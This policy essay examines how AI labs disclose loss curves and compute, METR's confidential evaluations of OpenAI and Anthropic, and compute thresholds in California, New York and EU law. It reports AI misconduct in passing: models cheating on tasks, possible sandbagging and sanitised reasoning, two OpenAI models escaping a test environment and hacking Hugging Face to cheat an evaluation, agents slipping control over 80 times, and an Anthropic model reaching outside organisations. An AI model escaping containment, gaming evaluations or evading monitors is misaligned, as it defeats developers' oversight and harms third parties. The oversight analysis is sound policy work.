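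These snapshots are from a single autumn. Forecasters would need the same information for earlier years to tell whether the delay has been growing, and therefore whether public trends understate the pace of progress.

### What stayed secret

Raschka called OpenAI's release "great and rare transparency", which was true of the history of pretraining. Outsiders could see when loss had stalled and recovered, and that the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code must be below 0.732. OpenAI did not disclose how it achieved the recovery or what resources that took.

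OpenAI's 2023 scaling chart, in the GPT-4 report, plotted loss against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, but gave no dates for the smaller models. Its 2026 chart gives dates but no compute. If OpenAI had used the same code sample for both, an outsider could find GPT-4 on each chart, extend the 2023 curve down to Astra's loss, and estimate how many times GPT-4's compute the old methods would have needed to reach it. That number would combine the effects of more compute and better methods, which an outsider could separate if they also knew Astra's actual compute.

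The step is probably impossible with the published figures. OpenAI calls the 2026 sample its "current" main evaluation dataset, which suggests that it has used others, and it has not said how the samples compare. It also keeps Astra's compute secret. Anthropic disclosed slightly more about compute. It said on the same day that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it did not give a figure for any model on the curve.

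Kaplan drew a strong conclusion from data that readers can't see. He thinks better methods have driven so much of recent progress that a model's loss now indicates its ability far better than its training compute does, and that a lab might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published either the loss, compute and date for each Claude model or a scaling curve for each generation of methods. Competitors could also use either to learn how efficient Anthropic has become, which is presumably why it published neither.

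The public may have learned more from the disclosures than official overseers and appointed evaluators did. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's October assessment of Anthropic already contained equivalent loss figures, though he says in the passage Mowshowitz reproduces that he has no private information. If he is right, METR had the Claude curve weeks before forecasters did.

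Cotra hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. Anthropic published a loss curve within a week of his appeal. Google and the other leading closed labs had apparently not published one by 7 December. Developers that release their base models' weights, including several Chinese companies, have less need to publish a curve, because anyone can measure those models' loss on any text they choose, as Ivanov did with 19 of them. For Google's Gemini models, outsiders still had only release dates, prices and test scores.

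## Evaluators who see internal data but cannot publish it

METR has worked under confidentiality agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Between August 2025 and November 2026, it came to rely less on its own tests of finished models and more on the companies' records. METR learned more from these records, but its readers had less evidence they could check.

### OpenAI's answers about GPT-5

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. METR assessed whether the model, or a slightly improved successor, could contribute to a catastrophic loss of human control over AI. It did not assess misuse, or whether the model's aims matched its developer's.

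METR could observe some things directly, such as which tasks GPT-5 completed and when it cheated. To draw conclusions about risk, it also needed to know how OpenAI had developed the model. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms will look weaker than it is. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, partly to check for deliberate underperformance, and judged it unlikely. But written reasoning is poor evidence if the developer has trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, and an outsider can't rule that out by using the finished model.

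This is why the assurance checklist that OpenAI completed mattered. METR relied on the answers to trust both the monitoring results and the capability scores, so a false answer could have undermined its conclusions without changing any score. Conclusions about near-future models depended even more on OpenAI, because only the company knew what it planned to train next.

Readers could not judge how firm the assurances were, because the published report left out some of the checklist's exact language. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions, which also included details of the checklist, and said that none of them affected the conclusions. But the wording matters, because a company that says it did not do something gives a firmer assurance than one that says it knows of no such case.

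Later evaluations also relied on company information. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from material that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this material with its own tests over ten working days.

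### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low chance of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

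METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on a private supplement that contained the survey questions, an internal review, and some results of Anthropic's own checks for faster research. METR also used material from its earlier review of another Anthropic report, for which the company had answered more than two dozen questions.

This access exposed an error in Anthropic's report. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. It had already disclosed that five of them first gave answers implying more risk, and that it had followed up with them. Through correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

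The survey had larger problems. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Participants learned from the survey that their answers would help decide whether to rule a risk in or out, and the questions were about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also had a general reason to distrust such surveys. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

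METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report (METR, 2026). Evidence from outside the company largely persuaded it, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Private access helped METR find faults in the argument more than it helped establish the conclusion. Public use can't provide that reassurance about a model that a lab keeps for its own staff.

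METR also objected to the threshold because AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. METR suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs as earlier warning signs. Forecasters want the same figures to estimate whether automated research would accelerate itself.

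### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Besides the benchmark, compute and staffing data, METR saw internal training metrics and talked to researchers who could explain them. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

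The investigators wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the cause. They compared growth in AECI, Anthropic's capability index, since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
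| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty, even though most of the alternatives fitted the data about as well. The 1.4 figure may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A reader with only the published analysis could believe in almost no acceleration or in a near tripling. METR's more confident judgement also drew on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

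The cause is even harder to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

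The index may also miss some of the abilities that matter most for research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal model, "Model 2", that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on AECI. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for that purpose and left out many general skills. If so, an outsider who had only its AECI score would have underestimated how much it could speed up Anthropic's work.

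### The factor of two

The exact size of the acceleration mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Models cross the threshold if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

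The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

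The missing qualification contains no training method or compute figure, so I can't see how publishing it would have helped a competitor, and the usual commercial argument does not explain why Anthropic left it out. In this case METR's access improved public knowledge, and Anthropic evidently allowed the comparison to appear.

The correction came late, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. At 29 AECI points a year, roughly METR's estimate of the recent pace, Anthropic would have gained about nine points in that time.

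### How forecasters used the estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week of METR's report. Its *AI 2027* scenario had described AI taking over AI research in 2027, but its members had since moved to later dates. In August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, put only a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. After the report, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

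They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the scenario. This matches METR's figure of a twofold acceleration raised to the power of 0.8, which attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale. A 50% share would give 1.4-fold. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for one of the two numbers behind the forecast, so the public has to take that number on trust.

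Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Suppose progress is the sum of growth in training compute, c, and growth in the efficiency of methods, m. If c stays the same while the total doubles, then

new m / old m = 2 + c/m

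If compute contributed half as much as methods, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast, or 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. New methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research advances.

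This is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence, given what METR's 2025 trial found about programmers' impressions of their own speed. The calculation also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula gives about a threefold increase in labour, before any allowance for harder ideas.

Tom Davidson made a smaller change in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which took the findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. A doubling of progress through extra labour counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits research, though that shortage could still become a problem later.

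Davidson's argument also shows why the redacted evidence about causes matters to forecasters. If AI caused the acceleration, better models add more research labour than Davidson had thought. If something else did, such as reinforcement learning making progress easier, a given amount of research produces more improvement. Either would strengthen the feedback loop, but at different points, and outsiders can't tell how much to revise their estimate of each effect.

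### Rebuilding the chart

One reader, dprkay (2026), tried to learn more from the AECI chart that METR was able to publish. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay had Claude redraw the chart without METR's trend lines and then with several different ones. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones, so dprkay took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differed from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Another unnamed model scored so well that dprkay guessed it belonged to the Mythos family.

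dprkay's estimate depended heavily on the treatment of Mythos, Anthropic's new and larger tier of models. METR had rejected the idea that the arrival of Mythos was only a single jump, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points quite well. dprkay tentatively concluded that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had doubled only recently. Knowing each model's training compute would help test this, because a larger training run could explain a jump. METR had seen the compute data, but readers had only its statement that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

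A month later, Kaplan published AECI scores for three internal models. The scores rise by about 42 points a year, which fits dprkay's idea of a recent increase, though three scores with an uncertainty of perhaps several points can't establish a trend. By then, Anthropic had released some of the kind of information that readers had been trying to infer.

### Withheld examples and Anthropic's monitoring

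METR had also reviewed a different section of the August report, on the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

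After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz, commenting on the public report, had asked whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had discovered earlier incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. METR could confirm that the withheld evidence supported such doubts, but readers could not tell how much weaker the monitoring was.

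Such examples might help someone evade the monitoring, which can be a good reason to withhold them. This reason does not apply to a regulator that can keep them secret, and a regulator would need them to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Forecasters would gain little from them.

### Access by consent

METR has no legal right to AI companies' internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to invite it back. The terms on which METR can publish have also varied.

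| Work | Main evidence from the company | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Early access, checklist answers | Some redactions |
| Automated-research review, early 2026 | Private supplement, correspondence | Redaction and a general veto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Access to the model and its reasoning, questionnaire | Approval before publication |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | Could review and edit METR's text |
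| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information |

Anthropic did not use its veto in early 2026 or redact anything from that review. It also let METR announce that a review was under way, so readers would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. For the November assessment, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rights make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but they don't let anyone else examine the evidence.

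METR's criticisms are reason to think that it has not simply told Anthropic what it wanted to hear, but an honest evaluator can still be wrong. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team did not agree unanimously on the main estimate. When METR analysed OpenAI's published loss figures later that month, gw could point to an explanation that METR had left out, but outsiders cannot do the same for evidence they have not seen.

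Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a growth rate or the wording of a risk estimate. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

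Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made a broader case against private judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can verify a standardised claim by a settled method, but the study of loss-of-control risk has neither standardised claims nor settled methods. Researchers still disagree about what counts as evidence, and they can't develop standards if each assessment depends on the opinion of a few people with access. By this argument, confidential review is well suited to checking a simple quantity such as training compute, but much less suited to deciding why research has accelerated.

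METR has since proposed a way for companies to work with it to produce and share more evidence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators examine three subjects: a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding worse misalignment, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up improvements in its models. Studying the third subject would repeat the Anthropic investigation at other labs, and forecasters could then see whether those labs had accelerated too. But the proposal still depends on developers agreeing to take part and to release the results.

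Anthropic also supports placing evaluators inside labs. Dario Amodei included this in November among the requirements that a law should impose on frontier developers, and Kaplan proposed it in December as part of an alternative to limits on pretraining loss. Permanent evaluators could follow a model from its first internal use, instead of reporting on it nearly four months later. They would also know if the company stopped giving them information, whereas a visitor who receives selected records might not. To be independent, they would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw after a critical finding, and someone outside the company would have to decide which redactions were justified.

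## Compute thresholds in the California and New York laws

METR sees a company's records only if the company agrees, but California and New York impose legal duties on developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither requires developers to disclose how many operations they used.

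### What the laws require

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL is therefore a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold on its own. Including later training partly answers Caputo's objection that such laws cover only pretraining.

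A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as supported languages and intended uses. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

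Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year.

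Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute threshold, revenue test and grounds for redaction as California's law, and differs mainly in reporting and penalties.

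| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
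| Company registration | None | Owners, offices and contacts, renewed every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Training compute | No duty to report | No duty to report |

In both states these penalties apply only to large developers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the chip price assumed earlier, so California's maximum penalty is less than 1% of the cost of training the smallest model the law covers.

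Outsiders can't reliably tell which models the laws cover. Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute, for example, ranges from below the threshold to above it. A company's publications don't reliably show whether a model is covered either, because a developer may voluntarily publish a safety report on a smaller model. If it publishes nothing, the model may be exempt or the developer may be breaking the law.

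### Smaller models from a covered company

Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including RL, which showed that this uncertainty affects models at the frontier. California's legislators had said they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They foresaw that less advanced models might one day need rules too, but the law has no provision for a leading model trained with less compute than the threshold.

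Anthropic itself is probably still covered. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov tentatively puts Opus 5.5 above the threshold with Mythos and Fable, and puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below it. Each model's compute still matters because most of SB 53's duties apply to individual frontier models, as the table shows for a large developer.

| Duty | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Smaller model from the same company |
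|---|---|---|
| Publish a report at release | Required | Voluntary |
| Include the model in the safety framework | Required | Voluntary |
| Send officials summaries of internal-use risks | Required | Voluntary |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |
| Make no misleading statements about its catastrophic risk | Required | Not covered |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers to the authorities | Required | Required |

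The public has lost little from the gap in Anthropic's case. The company published a risk report on Opus 4.6, one of the models that Nesov places below the threshold, and let METR review the section on automated research. However, if Nesov is right, California could not have compelled Anthropic to publish that assessment, and Anthropic could legally publish less about its next such model. A developer with no model above the threshold would not even have to meet the last duty in the table. If Kaplan is right that a lab could stay at the frontier without crossing the threshold, the problem may extend to major companies.

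Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, could widen the gap. The legal definition counts work on "a preceding foundation model", but it does not clearly count the compute used to train a separate teacher model. New York's original law had a rule for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. The amended law has no such rule.

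### The Hugging Face incident

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold is too high. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had not yet released either model. The relevant duty was to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

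California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish was therefore right that the law did not cover the incident. But "reporting threshold" could refer to either the severity of an incident or a model's compute. OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, and Anthropic has no access to it.

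The definition of an incident could have excluded the hack whatever the models' compute. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm on the catastrophic scale described above
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

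The hack apparently injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Whether the models deceived OpenAI, and whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe, is debatable. McCandlish's explanation is correct only if the hack met this definition and the models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. If the hack did not meet the definition, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have made no difference.

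Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a cost test, but its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A definition like that would have helped more in this case than a lower compute threshold, provided the models were large enough to be covered.

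OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, responded to the hack by asking California to expand the law. The company wanted it to set stronger security requirements and to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. SB 53 already covers incidents involving unreleased frontier models, but developers can't report incidents they don't notice. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost.

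### What California officials can verify

In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but they suggest that officials might be slow to obtain compute records from an unwilling company.

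Officials can easily check whether a developer has published its framework and reports, and can check its revenue against financial accounts. To penalise a large developer for failing to report on a model, they would also have to prove that training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep records of training compute, so officials may have to work out the total from chip use and training logs.

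Legislators removed two provisions that might have helped. An analysis for the California State Assembly says they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Both changes addressed opponents' concerns, as did raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

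In *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California should carry out the law. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They conclude that the state needs better ways to evaluate those claims and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also describe which companies to cover as one of the first choices California faces. So far, the state has relied on companies' claims about compute much more than it has checked them.

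For now, employees may be the best check on whether companies apply the compute threshold correctly. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Treating a model above the threshold as exempt would be such a violation. However, these protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who knew the compute total but had no such role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

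California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule will apply to them, and whether other people can verify the answer. The present threshold is easy for developers to apply in advance but hard for others to verify.

### A lower line and its opponents

Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. It now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which outsiders could check more easily. Epoch's entire range of training compute estimates for Opus 4 is above 10²⁵, so even an error of several times would not change whether the model crosses that threshold.

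David Sacks objects that the lower figure would cover the wrong companies. In October 2026 he wrote that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at the prices used above, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If California lowered its compute threshold for all developers, such a start-up would have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, though it would not face the heavier duties or the penalties. The objection is much weaker against a rule limited to large developers, which Anthropic recommends. But more companies will pass a fixed revenue threshold as they grow, so "eventually" is fair if nobody updates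 the bill.

A compute threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Forethought assumes, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. Anthropic's proposal would delay the need for revision but wouldn't eliminate it.

### Spending and capability

New York's original law classed a company as a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

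Both tests have weaknesses. A lab funded by investors can train a frontier model before it has $500 million in sales, so the revenue test would not cover it. The spending test would probably have covered that lab, but only if the lab had a frontier model and counted its costs honestly. A company that owns its chips has to set its own hourly cost for using them, and may choose a low figure.

In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using a company's total spending on AI research and development to decide whether the law covers it. That total would include spending on experiments that produce better methods, so a company could not avoid coverage by training its models more efficiently. Without another condition, the law would also cover a company that spent heavily on harmless AI research.

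Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it could cause harm on the same scale as a catastrophic risk in California's law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a danger within 72 hours, and a federal judge would then decide whether to stop the release. TechSpot mocks the cut-off because $999 million of damage would apparently be acceptable. The cut-off would also be hard to apply, since nobody can measure the probability of a disaster as precisely as the bill states its size.

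A developer also can't use a capability test to find out before training whether the law will apply, and someone has to decide which models to test. Caputo raised this problem about the European law, under which officials can start from a definite compute figure. The table compares the options.

| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it catch an efficient frontier model? |
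|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Usually | Often not | Not reliably |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Usually | More easily for leading models | For now |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, if accounts are public | If the company has large sales |
| Research spending | Mostly | Partly | If the company spends heavily |
| Measured capability | No | Only with access to the model | Yes |

The most promising approach is to use company size and a low compute threshold to determine whose models evaluators test, and then base the strictness of the duties on the results. Smaller companies would avoid most of the burden, and a large developer could not escape scrutiny by improving its methods for a year or two.

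That arrangement would still depend on a secret number, but New York could, without new legislation, require developers to report it to the state. The RAISE Act lets the office that will enforce it add reporting requirements and decide what goes into each large developer's registration, so the office could ask for the training compute of every model. This would help officials, but it would help forecasters only if the office also published the figures.

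However, registration applies only to companies that already have a frontier model or have begun to train one. A company that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or wrongly claimed to have stopped there, would not have to register and so would never report the figure. To get these figures, legislators would have to require compute reports from every company above the revenue threshold, or for every model above a much lower compute threshold.

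## Confidential reporting to governments

The European Union, unlike California and New York, requires developers to tell officials when a model's training compute passes a threshold. The United States had a similar rule, for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, between October 2023 and January 2025. Since then, it has relied on companies to volunteer information. Researchers and one AI company's chief executive have proposed schemes that would give officials more information and let them verify it.

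### The European notice and the file behind it

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission says this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing a systemic risk once it finds out.

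The duty starts early because companies allocate compute before they train, according to Mishcon's copy of the Act's explanatory text (*Recital 112*). A company that has reserved chips for a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows before training begins that it will exceed the threshold. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before outsiders can test it, compare its price or measure its response times.

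Besides the short notice, the Act requires companies to keep much more detailed technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must include, such as the architecture and parameter count, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the source and amount of the data and how the company selected it, training compute, training time and energy use. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, provides a form for recording this information. Companies must give the parameter count to at least two significant figures, for example, and the form marks which answers are for the AI Office and which are for businesses that build on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's documentation requirements.

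The Act's recitals count compute more broadly than California's law does. If a large model generates training text for a small one, the compute used to generate that text counts towards the small model's total. The recitals do not mention the compute used to train the large model.

Even the complete file would leave out much of what a forecaster needs, because neither the annex nor the form covers scaling laws, loss curves or failed runs. An official with the file on GPT-5.2 would have known the model's size and compute, but not that its loss had barely changed since GPT-4.

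The public receives a summary of the training data, which the company writes using a Commission template. The company names the large public datasets it used and the web domains that supplied most of its scraped text. It does not have to say how much of the mixture came from each source, and it reports the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both Gopher and Chinchilla, even though they were compared to show the effect of training on different amounts of data.

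Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in everything else they receive. They may request only information that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must store it with adequate security.

### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, restrict the model's sale, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer, which makes a compute figure reported to the Commission more credible than the same figure in a blog post.

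The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations.

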